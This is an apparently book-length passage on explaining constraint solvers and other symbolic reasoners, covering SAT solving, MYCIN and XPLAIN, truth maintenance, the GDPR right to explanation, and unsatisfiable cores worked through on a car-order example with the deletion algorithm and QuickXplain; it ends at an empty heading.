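# Explaining constraint solvers and other symbolic reasoners

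## Constraint models, solvers and what there is to explain

Symbolic reasoners are computer programs that work from an explicit description of a problem, which people write in a formal language and can read. They include constraint solvers, which draw up rosters, timetables and production schedules; planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal; and rule-based systems, which derive conclusions from "if ... then" rules. Their answers are often still hard to understand. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces research on explaining such systems back more than four decades, well before the present interest in explaining neural networks.

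Guns, Laage and Poveda describe a practical need for explanation in aircraft manufacturing, where human planners assign teams to logistical operations. A technical malfunction or unsuitable weather can disrupt the schedule so badly that no valid schedule remains, and someone then has to find out why.

### A problem written as constraints

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a flat and each agree to cook once between Monday and Wednesday. No two can cook on the same day, Ana cannot cook on Monday, and Ben must cook before Cleo. To state this problem for a computer, we introduce a *variable* for each unknown, here the cooking days a, b and c. Each variable has a *domain*, the set of values it can take, here {1, 2, 3} for Monday to Wednesday. The *constraints* are the conditions the values must meet: a, b and c all differ, a ≠ 1, and b < c.

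Variables, domains and constraints form a *constraint satisfaction problem*. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a triple (X, D, C). The written description of the problem is a *constraint model*. A *solution* gives each variable one value from its domain and makes every constraint true. The flatmates' problem has two solutions: Ben, Ana and Cleo cook in that order, or Ben, Cleo and Ana do. If Ben could not cook on Monday either, the problem would have no solution and would be *unsatisfiable*.

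SAT, short for satisfiability, is the simplest version of the same idea. Its variables can only be true or false, and its constraints are *clauses*, which join variables or their negations with "or". Take the three clauses (x or y), (not x) and (not y). The second makes x false and the third makes y false, so the first cannot hold. The formula is unsatisfiable, although any two of its clauses can hold together. Larger problems fit this format too. The flatmates' problem, for example, needs nine variables, such as "Ana cooks on Tuesday". In theory, SAT is a standard example of a hard problem, since nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. In practice, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023), a breakthrough around the millennium made SAT programs faster by orders of magnitude, and they are now used in all areas of technology.

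### What a solver does

A *solver* is a general program that searches for values meeting all the constraints, or establishes that there are none. It guesses, works out what follows from the guess, and learns from dead ends. On the flatmates' problem, it might start by ruling out Wednesday for Ben and Monday for Cleo, because Ben cooks before Cleo. Ruling out impossible values like this is called *propagation*. Ben now has Monday or Tuesday left, and Ana and Cleo each have Tuesday or Wednesday. The solver guesses Tuesday for Ben. Cleo must then take Wednesday, and so must Ana, because Tuesday is taken. This breaks the condition that the days differ, so the solver records a new constraint, b ≠ 2, and undoes the guess. Only Monday remains for Ben. The solver then guesses Tuesday for Ana, which leaves Wednesday for Cleo and completes a solution.

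SAT solvers follow the same cycle with clauses. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) lists the cycle's parts as decisions, propagation, analysis of each conflict to produce a *learned clause*, and occasional restarts of the search.

A different solver might not have guessed a day for Ben. Only Tuesday and Wednesday are available to Ana and Cleo, so they fill both days, and a propagation method that handles all three people together can immediately conclude that Ben cooks on Monday. Propagation methods differ in strength, as Bleukx and colleagues note, and the stronger ones often take more time. Two solvers can therefore reach the same correct conclusion in different ways, and neither has to resemble human reasoning.

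### From the user's terms to the solver's

"All three days differ" is a *user-level constraint*, a condition as a person would write it. Modelling systems such as MiniZinc and CPMpy accept it in that form and translate it into *solver-level constraints*, the simpler ones that a particular solver can handle. One solver may need it as a ≠ b, a ≠ c and b ≠ c. A SAT solver needs three clauses for each of those, one per day, such as "Ana does not cook on Monday or Ben does not cook on Monday", which makes nine clauses in total. One of the nine keeps Ben and Cleo from both cooking on Monday, and a direct translation of "Ben before Cleo" produces the same clause. Someone who finds it in the solver's records cannot tell from the clause alone which user-level constraint it came from.

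Translation can also add variables. Let two jobs share a machine, the first lasting four hours and the second six, with starting times x and y. Either the first job ends before the second begins or the reverse holds: (x + 4 ≤ y) or (y + 6 ≤ x). Solvers typically do not accept this compound condition as it stands. Bleukx and colleagues show how the modelling system gets round the difficulty with two new true/false variables, here p and q, and three constraints:

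- if p is true, then y − x ≥ 4;
- if q is true, then x − y ≥ 6;
- p or q is true.

The possible starting times stay the same. But p and q are *auxiliary variables*, which don't correspond to anything the user wrote, so the user learns nothing from an explanation that mentions p.

In industrial problems, the two levels are very far apart. *WhyUnsat* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2026) describes a scheduling problem with 200 tasks and six machines. Its translation has about 22,000 variables and 1.5 million clauses. The single condition that no two tasks run at once on machine 3 accounts for 132,803 of those clauses.

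### Three things to explain, and four questions about the answer

Someone who asks for an explanation may be asking about the constraint model, the solver's run or the answer. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) make the corresponding division for planners between the problem description, the algorithm and the resulting plan. They say that an account of the algorithm's steps helps developers debug the search, while end users mostly want an explanation in terms of the problem description, which would hold whichever algorithm had found the plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also separates explanations of the algorithm from those that don't depend on it, and finds that most research is on the latter, because one can examine a plan's properties without knowing how the planner arrived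 at it.

The field uses the word "explain" on both sides of this division. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a learned clause as one that "explains the inconsistency", but that explanation is for the solver. Bogaerts, Gamba and colleagues, in *Step-Wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, state that such clauses are meant for efficient propagation, not for people to interpret. So Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, in *Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction*, sort explanation methods partly by whether they serve a user or the search, and partly by whether they are built into one solver or work with any solver.

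About the answer, a user can ask four questions:

- Why is there no solution?
- Why does this variable have this value?
- Why this solution and not another?
- Why is this solution optimal?

Chakraborti and colleagues give nearly the same list of questions for plans, replacing the question about a value with "why is this action in the plan?"

The other questions lead back to the one about missing solutions. A value follows from the constraints exactly when adding its denial leaves no solution. Asking why Ben has to cook on Monday is therefore the same as asking why the flatmates' problem becomes unsatisfiable when b ≠ 1 is added. Optimality works the same way. If the flatmates want Cleo's turn to come as early as possible, the best day is Tuesday, because Ben must cook first and so adding c < 2 leaves no solution.

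The answer to a *contrastive question*, "Why this and not that?", depends on whether the constraints allow the alternative. Ana does not cook on Monday because of the constraint she asked for, and adding a = 1 leaves no solution. She could cook on either Tuesday or Wednesday, and unless the flatmates have stated a preference, nothing in the constraint model favours one over the other. The solver's result has her cooking on Tuesday only because of the order of its guesses. An honest explanation has to make clear that this choice was arbitrary, so that anyone who dislikes the result can add a preference and solve again.

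### The contrast with a learned black box

A neural network that classifies images or scores loan applications computes its outputs from many numerical parameters fitted to data, and it contains no readable statement of the reasons for them. To explain an output, researchers commonly apply a separate *post-hoc* method, which approximates the network's behaviour and may get it wrong.

Bogaerts and colleagues contrast research on black boxes, which tries to show which parts of the input matter to the learned model, sometimes only by a local approximation, with constraint satisfaction, where the problem starts from an explicit specification that an explanation can refer to directly. The explanation can be a part of the constraint model, such as a few conflicting wishes, or a deduction from the model. Either kind can be tested by searching for a solution that satisfies the constraints the explanation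 names but contradicts its conclusion. If one exists, the explanation is wrong. *Explainable Planning* (2017) makes a similar case for planners, whose written models form "a familiar and common basis for communication with users", though it concedes that planning algorithms still work very differently from human problem-solving.

This advantage is limited, because the test establishes only that the conclusion follows from the constraints, not that the constraints are true. If Ana's Monday evening class has ended and nobody has updated the constraint model, the explanation "Ana cannot cook on Monday" passes the test but is false. A readable constraint model also does not guarantee that the solver has followed it correctly. Bleukx and colleagues point to numerous reports of solvers returning faulty answers, which is one reason researchers have built solvers that write out a checkable proof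 of their results.

### Why the answer still needs explaining

Čyras and colleagues do not think a user can get an explanation just by reading the constraint model, even if it contains all the reasons. They write that modern symbolic systems "can hardly be called explainable *just by virtue of being symbolic*".

One obstacle is that constraints interact. No constraint in the flat example mentions both Ben and Monday, yet Ben has to cook on Monday. That conclusion needs all three constraints, since removing any one would let Ben cook on another day. A reader can work this out for three constraints in a minute or so, but not for several hundred. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) reports the same problem in answer set programming, a rule-based language for search problems, where large programs may have many rules to trace and how to give a more concise, higher-level account remains an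 open question. Unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of constraints from the problem that cannot all hold together, reduce what a user has to read but do not always supply the insight. Sometimes the satisfying explanation of a failure would be a hidden "lemma", an intermediate fact that appears nowhere in the program but that a person who knows the domain would recognise at once. According to the same survey, it is not known how a computer could derive such explanations.

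Following the solver's run does not avoid this problem. Hard problems involve far more guesses and dead ends than anyone could read, and the guesses mostly reflect how the solver was engineered. SAT solvers commonly choose the next variable by scoring how active it has recently been in the search. They also have to limit how many learned clauses they keep because, as *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* explains, too many slow down propagation and fill the memory. Even when a system can print every rule it used, as early rule-based systems could, the list leaves out the strategy behind the steps. Whatever the solver does record is also in solver-level terms, so a user who wants to know about machine 3 would find some of the 132,803 clauses, mixed with auxiliary variables, and would have to translate them back.

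Someone who knows and accepts the constraint model faces all of these difficulties, but the person affected by the answer may neither know the model nor accept it. Chakraborti and colleagues trace an end user's need for explanation to two differences between people and planners. People have much less computing ability, so they may fail to derive the plan even from the same description. They may also understand the problem differently, and the plan may really be a poor one for the problem as they understand it. If neither difference exists, they add, there is nothing to explain. The second difference is harder to address with the methods that constraint research is best at, because a deduction persuades only people who accept its premises. A nurse who thinks a staffing rule is unfair will get little from a proof that the roster obeys it.

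Nurses are the running example in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling*, where Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018) write that users often regard an optimisation solver as an "unexplainable black box" because solvers express the conditions for an optimal solution in formal mathematics. They make this remark to motivate their method, not to report a survey of users, so "often" is their impression. It is plausible, and it fits the terms used in the survey by Čyras and colleagues. There, a system is interpretable *to* a particular person if that person can attach meaning to its parts, and explainable if it also produces reasons which that person can understand. On this usage, decision trees and logic programs count as transparent and large neural networks do not, but explaining even the transparent systems is not trivial. The analyst who wrote a hospital's constraint model can read it line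 by line, but a nurse who asks whether the roster is fair has probably never seen the model and could not read its notation.

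## Why MYCIN's readable rules did not explain its advice

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge written as explicit rules. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. They expected physicians to question its advice, so they gave it commands that displayed the rules behind each step. The commands worked as designed, but William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, was surprised by how little they could accomplish when he tried to use them to teach medical students.

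### Chaining backwards, and replaying the chain

Each MYCIN rule linked conditions to a conclusion. One rule, in English translation, is that if the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (roughly spherical), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

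MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collected the rules that could conclude something about the goal and tried them in turn. Any condition whose truth had not yet been established became a new goal, which it pursued in the same way. When it had no rules for a goal, it asked the physician.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the tree of goals that MYCIN recorded as it ran. For each goal, the tree lists the rules that the program tried and, for each rule that failed, the condition that made it fail. The WHY command moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to whatever established it.

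In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, the program printed Rule 37 and marked three of its conditions as already established: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give evidence of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one level and printed Rule 3, which uses the family to find the organism's identity. The physician then typed HOW to ask how MYCIN had established the oxygen condition, and the program cited Rule 27. For the Gram stain, HOW produced "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

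MYCIN could also answer some "why not?" questions. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it listed the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. On request, it reported that this rule had failed because it required a coccus and the organism was a rod.

All these answers had high *fidelity*, meaning they agreed with what the system computed. The explanation routines read the same rules and record as the reasoning routines, so they didn't need to approximate anything. The explanations also took little work to maintain, because the builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. The program could therefore print a new rule in English without anyone writing text for it.

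### What Clancey could not find in the rules

Clancey wanted to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program. His best-known example comes from a 1983 article that he later edited as a book chapter: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can read this rule, and MYCIN could print it along with the child's age, but could not give the reason for it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and that people do not want black teeth. The rule base contained none of these steps.

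The missing reason matters in practice because a physician who knows it also knows when to break the rule. When an infection could kill a young patient, it can be right to prescribe tetracycline and accept the discoloured teeth, but a reader who has only the rule cannot work that out.

The experts were not careless in leaving out the steps from tetracycline to black teeth. Those steps are the same for every child, so a program that only has to choose a drug never needs to go through them. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly did not normally think through the steps.

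Clancey saw two difficulties with writing the causes into the rules. First, causal explanation has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. He thought that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already know, so the right amount of detail depends on who is asking. Second, a causal account makes a poor procedure for diagnosis. A physician usually cannot observe how bacteria reached the brain, for example, and infers it from the diagnosis afterwards. The rules that find an answer efficiently may therefore be the wrong ones for explaining it.

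MYCIN's explanations also left out the strategy behind its questions. The WHY command gave the purpose of a question but never the reason for asking it before another one. Often there was no reason, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. For example, it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had the lower number.

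In other places the order was deliberate. The alcoholism rule has five conditions:

1. the infection is meningitis;
2. only circumstantial evidence is available;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is older than 17;
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The first three conditions in the rule set the context, and their order takes the program from a general diagnosis to a more specific one. The fourth keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. Only the fifth is the medical evidence the rule is about. Since all five have the same form, a physician reading the rule cannot tell which conditions are medical evidence and which control the order of questions.

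Clancey later rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which separated the strategy from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and a separate classification lists which causes are unusual. Separating the two took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules. Even after years on the project, Clancey could not recover the strategy just by reading the rules, so a newcomer had little chance of doing so.

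### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not much larger than its useful one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Swartout (1981) reports in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that some users wanted to know how the program had calculated something, some did not understand its terms, and some wanted a justification. One asked, for instance, why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not. The trials were informal and were not formally analyzed, so they show that users ask such questions but not how often.

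The digitalis program generated its explanations from its own code. A user who asked why it needed the patient's blood calcium level was told that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Longer printouts added that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and put an item on a list, which was only record-keeping. The programmer had known the medical reason but had not put it in the code. Swartout compares this to baking from a recipe, which a cook can do without knowing what the baking powder does.

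His remedy, XPLAIN, was to have another program write the digitalis advisor and record how it did so. That program drew on two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* held medical facts, mainly causes and effects. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The *domain principles* held general methods. One was to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that can cause a dangerous condition the drug can also cause.

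XPLAIN compared the principle with the model and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. For each match, it wrote a dosing instruction and stored it with the principle and facts it came from. When a user asked why the potassium level was needed, XPLAIN explained that low potassium and digitalis can each cause fibrillation, so the advisor lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. It could also leave record-keeping steps out of its explanations, because the principles marked them as such.

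Keeping facts and methods apart also makes the methods easier to reuse. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, notes that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a different domain model. He rebuilt major portions of the old advisor this way, but not all of it, and XPLAIN did not help users who misunderstood a term. Someone also has to write the facts and principles, and the explanations can't go beyond them. XPLAIN can state that low potassium affects the heart's rhythm, but it can't explain why unless the domain model includes a cause.

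Clancey later doubted that a rule has one correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he had thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is right. He by then preferred to call them a design rationale, which should state what was wrong with the previous version for the people using it. He also thought that any number of rationales for or against a rule were possible as circumstances changed. This seems right for a rule like the one on tetracycline, which weighs a cosmetic harm against a medical benefit. It is less persuasive for the effect of potassium on the heart, which is a matter of fact.

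### Truth maintenance: recorded reasoning in general

MYCIN's tree of goals belonged to one program. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a separate component that keeps such records for any reasoning program that supplies them. Each time the reasoner draws a conclusion, it passes the conclusion and its premises to the component, which stores the link between them as a *justification*. (Clancey and Swartout used this word for the reason a rule is sound, which Doyle's justifications don't record.) Some premises are *assumptions*, which the reasoner accepts for the time being. If the reasoner withdraws an assumption, the component follows the links forward and drops every conclusion that has no other support. If the reasoner reaches a contradiction, the component follows the links backward to the assumptions responsible, and the reasoner has to give up at least one of them.

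Doyle's system maintains a single set of current beliefs. Johan de Kleer's *assumption-based* version, published in 1986, tracks many possible sets at once. It gives each conclusion a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. For example, the flatmates' three conditions from the previous section can serve as assumptions: D (different days), A (Ana not on Monday) and C (Ben before Cleo).

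"Cleo does not cook on Monday" follows from C alone, so its label is {C}. "Someone cooks on Monday" follows from D, because three people cooking on three different days fill all three days. Combining these two with A gives "Ben cooks on Monday", whose label is the union of their labels, {D, A, C}. Adding assumption B, that Ben cannot cook on Monday either, produces a contradiction with the label {D, A, C, B}. De Kleer called such a set a *nogood*, and in constraint solving it is called a minimal conflict. The system stores it and never again tries a combination of assumptions that contains all four.

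The labels can become very large. Suppose Ana has a second, independent reason for not cooking on Monday, a work shift S. "Ben cooks on Monday" then follows from either {D, A, C} or {D, S, C}, and its label must include both sets. If a conclusion depends on n intermediate steps, each with two independent reasons, every choice of one reason per step gives another smallest set, so the label contains 2ⁿ sets. Ten steps give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million. Doyle's system avoids this growth because it needs only one valid support for each current belief, but it has to revise its beliefs whenever an assumption changes.

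A more practical restriction of truth maintenance systems is that the reasoner must supply a justification for every inference. Dev Gupta and colleagues say this is why researchers looked for explanation methods that work with any constraint solver, including those that don't record justifications. A truth maintenance system would not have helped Clancey's students either. It could list the tetracycline rule among the assumptions behind a prescription, so that withdrawing the rule would reopen the choice of drug, but it could not explain why the rule was there.

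### What users made of the explanations

Clancey and Swartout argued from examples, while L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson ran a laboratory experiment to test whether the type of explanation matters to professional users. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system with three types of explanation. A *trace* shows the steps that led to a conclusion, a *justification* gives the grounds for the reasoning, and a *strategy* explanation sets out the system's overall plan for the problem. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) found that explanations could make the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and that justification was the most effective type for changing their attitudes.

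The result supports Clancey and Swartout, since the auditors were persuaded most by the kind of explanation MYCIN had lacked. But twenty people is a small sample, and acceptance is a doubtful measure of a good explanation. Swartout had hoped that explanations would help users notice when a system was working outside its competence, and a good explanation should then make users less willing to accept its advice. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, but a convincing justification for bad advice would also do the most damage in those fields.

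Using a simulated system is another limitation, one that Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) criticise as common in earlier research in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*. They also report from that research that users' expertise affects which explanations they choose and why they look for one. This fits Clancey's view that the right explanation depends on what the listener already knows, and it means that a ranking obtained with practising auditors may not hold for trainees.

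There is even less evidence from working systems, and it is more recent. *Merlin* is a commercial program for configuring products, built on a constraint solver. Its users choose options one by one and can run into contradictions. In interviews, ten employees of the company that makes it said that users could not understand these contradictions and so sent in faulty or imprecise error reports, which made support slow and expensive. In *Explainable AI for Constraint-Based Expert Systems*, Bode, Schemmer and Balyo (2022) added four kinds of explanation: a general text on how the system reasons, a short list of the components involved in the contradiction, an interactive tree of the implications between them, and a recommendation for resolving it. They then gave configuration tasks to two employees, only one of whom had access to the explanations. The text was well received, the list made the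 contradiction easier to understand, and the recommendation helped to resolve it, but the tree was hard to follow.

With only two participants, this study is closer to a design review than an experiment. Still, the part that caused trouble was the one most like a MYCIN trace. The general text was a fixed passage written in advance. Swartout called this "canned text" and considered it a weak method, because programmers can change the program and forget to update the text. But he was thinking of explanations for particular steps, and a general description of how a solver works goes out of date much more slowly.

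Traces may suit some professions better than others. *FÆRDXEL* (2024) describes an expert system for Danish traffic law that lets a user click through the argument for a conclusion, down to the facts of the case. The explanations stop there, just as MYCIN's stopped at "You said so". The legal experts who saw the system were sceptical at first, fearing biased data and wrong conclusions, but became enthusiastic once they understood how it worked. This feedback was informal, and enthusiasm for the project doesn't prove that its explanations are good. But lawyers have an advantage over Clancey's students because their rules come from legislation, and a legal explanation can often acceptably end with "because the statute requires it".

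### A legal duty to explain

European data protection law now contains a version of Clancey's point. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated credit assessment.

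The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step of the decision is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

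The case concerned credit scoring, and the Court did not consider rule bases or constraint models. MYCIN would probably fall outside the provision, since it advised a physician who made the decision. But the Court's reasoning depends on whether the person affected can understand the explanation, so it would apply equally to a fully automated system that used readable rules to refuse someone a benefit. Printing several hundred rules would amount to handing over the algorithm, and printing a long trace would amount to describing every step, but a trace of two or three plainly worded rules might well be enough.

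Rule-based systems are well suited to giving the kind of answer the Court suggested. The traffic-law system already lets a user add or remove facts and see how the conclusion changes, and a benefits office could use the same feature to tell an applicant that a lower income would have qualified. The applicant would still not know why the limit was set at that level. The judgment requires an account of the principles applied to someone's data, but it is doubtful that this includes a defence of those principles. A parent told that the program would have prescribed tetracycline to a nine-year-old would have the kind of answer the Court described, but would not learn that the drug is withheld from younger children because it can discolour developing teeth.

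## Unsatisfiable cores, shown on an impossible car order

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction to its assumptions only if the reasoner reports every inference. Another family of methods needs only a solver that takes any set of constraints and returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". These methods locate the cause of a failure by running the solver repeatedly on parts of the problem.

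The standard example is a car order, which O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems*, adapted from a 2004 paper by Ulrich Junker. A buyer has five wishes:

- c1: the options cost at most 3,000 in total;
- c2: a roof rack (500);
- c3: a convertible (500);
- c4: a CD player (500);
- c5: leather seats (2,600).

For technical reasons, convertibles cannot have roof racks. That rule is a *hard constraint*, which cannot be dropped. The buyer's wishes are *soft constraints*, which may be named in an explanation and dropped in a repair. The order fails both because it puts a roof rack on a convertible and because its four options cost 4,100.

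### Conflicts, relaxations and corrections

All five wishes form an unsatisfiable core, since they cannot all hold while the hard constraint is in force, but a buyer learns little from seeing the whole order again. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS), or minimal conflict, is a core that becomes satisfiable if the buyer drops any one member. The car order has four:

- {c2, c3}, because a convertible cannot have a roof rack;
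- {c1, c2, c5}, because a roof rack and leather seats cost 3,100;
- {c1, c3, c5}, because a convertible and leather seats cost 3,100;
- {c1, c4, c5}, because a CD player and leather seats cost 3,100.

"Minimal" means that no member is superfluous, not that the set is as small as possible, so the last three count as minimal even though {c2, c3} is smaller.

A *maximal relaxation* is a set of wishes that can hold together and to which the buyer cannot add any other wish. The wishes it leaves out form a *minimal correction set*, a smallest-by-inclusion set whose removal makes the order possible. There are five such pairs:

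| Maximal relaxation (keep) | Minimal correction set (give up) | Cost of options |
|---|---|---|
| c3, c4, c5 | c1, c2 | 3,600 |
| c2, c4, c5 | c1, c3 | 3,600 |
| c1, c3, c4 | c2, c5 | 1,000 |
| c1, c2, c4 | c3, c5 | 1,000 |
| c1, c5 | c2, c3, c4 | 2,600 |

If the buyer drops some wishes but leaves one MUS untouched, the order is still impossible. A correction set must therefore contain at least one member of every MUS, which makes it a *hitting set* of the MUSes. Conversely, if the buyer drops a hitting set, the remaining wishes contain no MUS. They must then be satisfiable, because any unsatisfiable set can be reduced to a MUS by removing superfluous members. So the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes.

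Conversely, each MUS is a minimal hitting set of the correction sets. A MUS that missed one of them would lie inside a maximal relaxation and so would be satisfiable. For example, {c1, c4, c5} contains c1 from the first two correction sets in the table, c5 from the next two and c4 from the last.

*Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) credits this duality to Raymond Reiter and to Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, who noted it in *model-based diagnosis*. That field starts from a description of how a device should behave and an observation that contradicts it. Papadopoulos (2011), in a doctoral thesis, describes a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis as a minimal set whose failure would make the observation possible. If a torch does not light, its battery, switch and bulb form a conflict, and each of them alone is a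 diagnosis.

Reiter's method finds the diagnoses by building a tree that branches on the members of a conflict. On the car order, it could start with {c2, c3}, so either the roof rack or the convertible must be dropped. Without the roof rack, {c1, c3, c5} is still a conflict. Dropping the budget or the leather seats as well completes the repairs {c1, c2} and {c2, c5}. Dropping both the roof rack and the convertible leaves the conflict {c1, c4, c5}, and dropping the CD player then completes {c2, c3, c4}. The branch that starts by dropping the convertible gives {c1, c3} and {c3, c5} in the same way.

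### Finding one conflict by deletion

The simplest way to find a MUS is the *deletion algorithm*. It starts with all the soft constraints and takes them one at a time. If the set is still unsatisfiable without the constraint, the algorithm deletes it for good. Otherwise the constraint stays. Testing c1 to c5 in order gives this run:

| Constraint tested | What is left without it | Result | Decision |
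|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | c2, c3, c4, c5 | unsatisfiable | delete c1 |
| c2 | c3, c4, c5 | satisfiable | keep c2 |
| c3 | c2, c4, c5 | satisfiable | keep c3 |
| c4 | c2, c3, c5 | unsatisfiable | delete c4 |
| c5 | c2, c3 | unsatisfiable | delete c5 |

The result, {c2, c3}, is minimal because a constraint stays only if removing it would make the set satisfiable, and later deletions cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable.

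Now suppose the algorithm tests c2 first, then c3, then the rest. The order is still impossible without the roof rack, so the algorithm removes c2. The CD player and leather seats still cost 3,100 without the convertible, so it removes c3 too. Removing any one of c1, c4 and c5 would now make the set satisfiable, so all three stay, and the result is {c1, c4, c5}.

The order of the tests therefore decides which reason the buyer sees. The first order produces an explanation about roof racks that doesn't mention money, and the second produces one entirely about money. Both explanations are correct, and the algorithm can return any MUS if it tests the constraints outside that MUS first. If the tests follow the order in which someone typed the constraints, the choice of explanation is arbitrary.

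Deletion needs n satisfiability checks for n soft constraints, and each check may be a hard search. Dev Gupta and colleagues describe a sequential method from 1993 that also needed a linear number of checks, which they say required too much computation for many problems.

### QuickXplain: fewer checks and a chosen order

Junker's *QuickXplain* saves checks by splitting the constraints into halves. While it searches one half, it treats the other as *background*, meaning constraints that it takes as fixed for the moment. Once it knows which members of the searched half belong to the conflict, it puts only those in the background and searches the other half. It needs the background because a conflict may have members in both halves, and searching each half on its own would miss such a conflict. According to Dev Gupta and colleagues, researchers long believed that this problem ruled out a recursive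 method.

QuickXplain takes the constraints in order of importance. Suppose the buyer ranks them leather seats, budget, CD player, roof rack, convertible. The algorithm puts the first two in the background and searches the other three, with the rule about roof racks always in force:

1. Leather seats and budget are satisfiable together, so the conflict needs something from the other three.
2. Adding the CD player makes the set unsatisfiable. The CD player therefore belongs to the conflict, and the roof rack and convertible are both superfluous.
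3. The CD player alone is satisfiable, so the conflict needs something from the leather seats and the budget.
4. The CD player and leather seats are satisfiable together, so the budget belongs to the conflict.
5. The CD player and budget are satisfiable together, so the leather seats belong to it too.

The result is {c1, c4, c5}. Check 2 removed two constraints at once, but five checks in total is no better than deletion. QuickXplain saves checks when the list is long and the conflict is short. Junker showed that if the conflict has k members out of n constraints, and the algorithm always splits in half, about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k checks are enough. For a conflict of two among 1,024 constraints, that is 40 checks, compared with 1,024 for deletion. But if all n constraints belong to the conflict, the formula gives 2n, and Dev Gupta and colleagues note that QuickXplain's worst case is no better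 than that of the 1993 method.

The ranking also gives a principled way to choose which conflict to show. Two conflicts are compared by the lowest-ranked constraint that only one of them contains, and the conflict without that constraint is preferred. Here every conflict except {c1, c4, c5} contains the convertible or the roof rack, the two lowest-ranked wishes, so {c1, c4, c5} is the *preferred conflict*. It shows the buyer that their three most important wishes clash, and that giving up the roof rack and the convertible would not make the order possible.

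A ranking also selects a *preferred relaxation*. The program goes down the ranking and adds each wish that still fits. The leather seats and then the budget fit, but none of the other options do, so this buyer would get {c1, c5}. A buyer who ranked the wishes in order from c1 to c5 would keep the budget, the roof rack and the CD player.

QuickXplain finds an irreducible subset for any property that is *monotone*, meaning that if a set has the property, so does every set that contains it. The algorithm can therefore be used beyond cars and constraint solving. Rodler (2020) formally proved it correct in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, partly because many debugging tools depend on its results, and proofs that those tools are correct would otherwise have a gap. He also thinks that people often understand the algorithm fully only after working through a proof.

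### The smallest conflict

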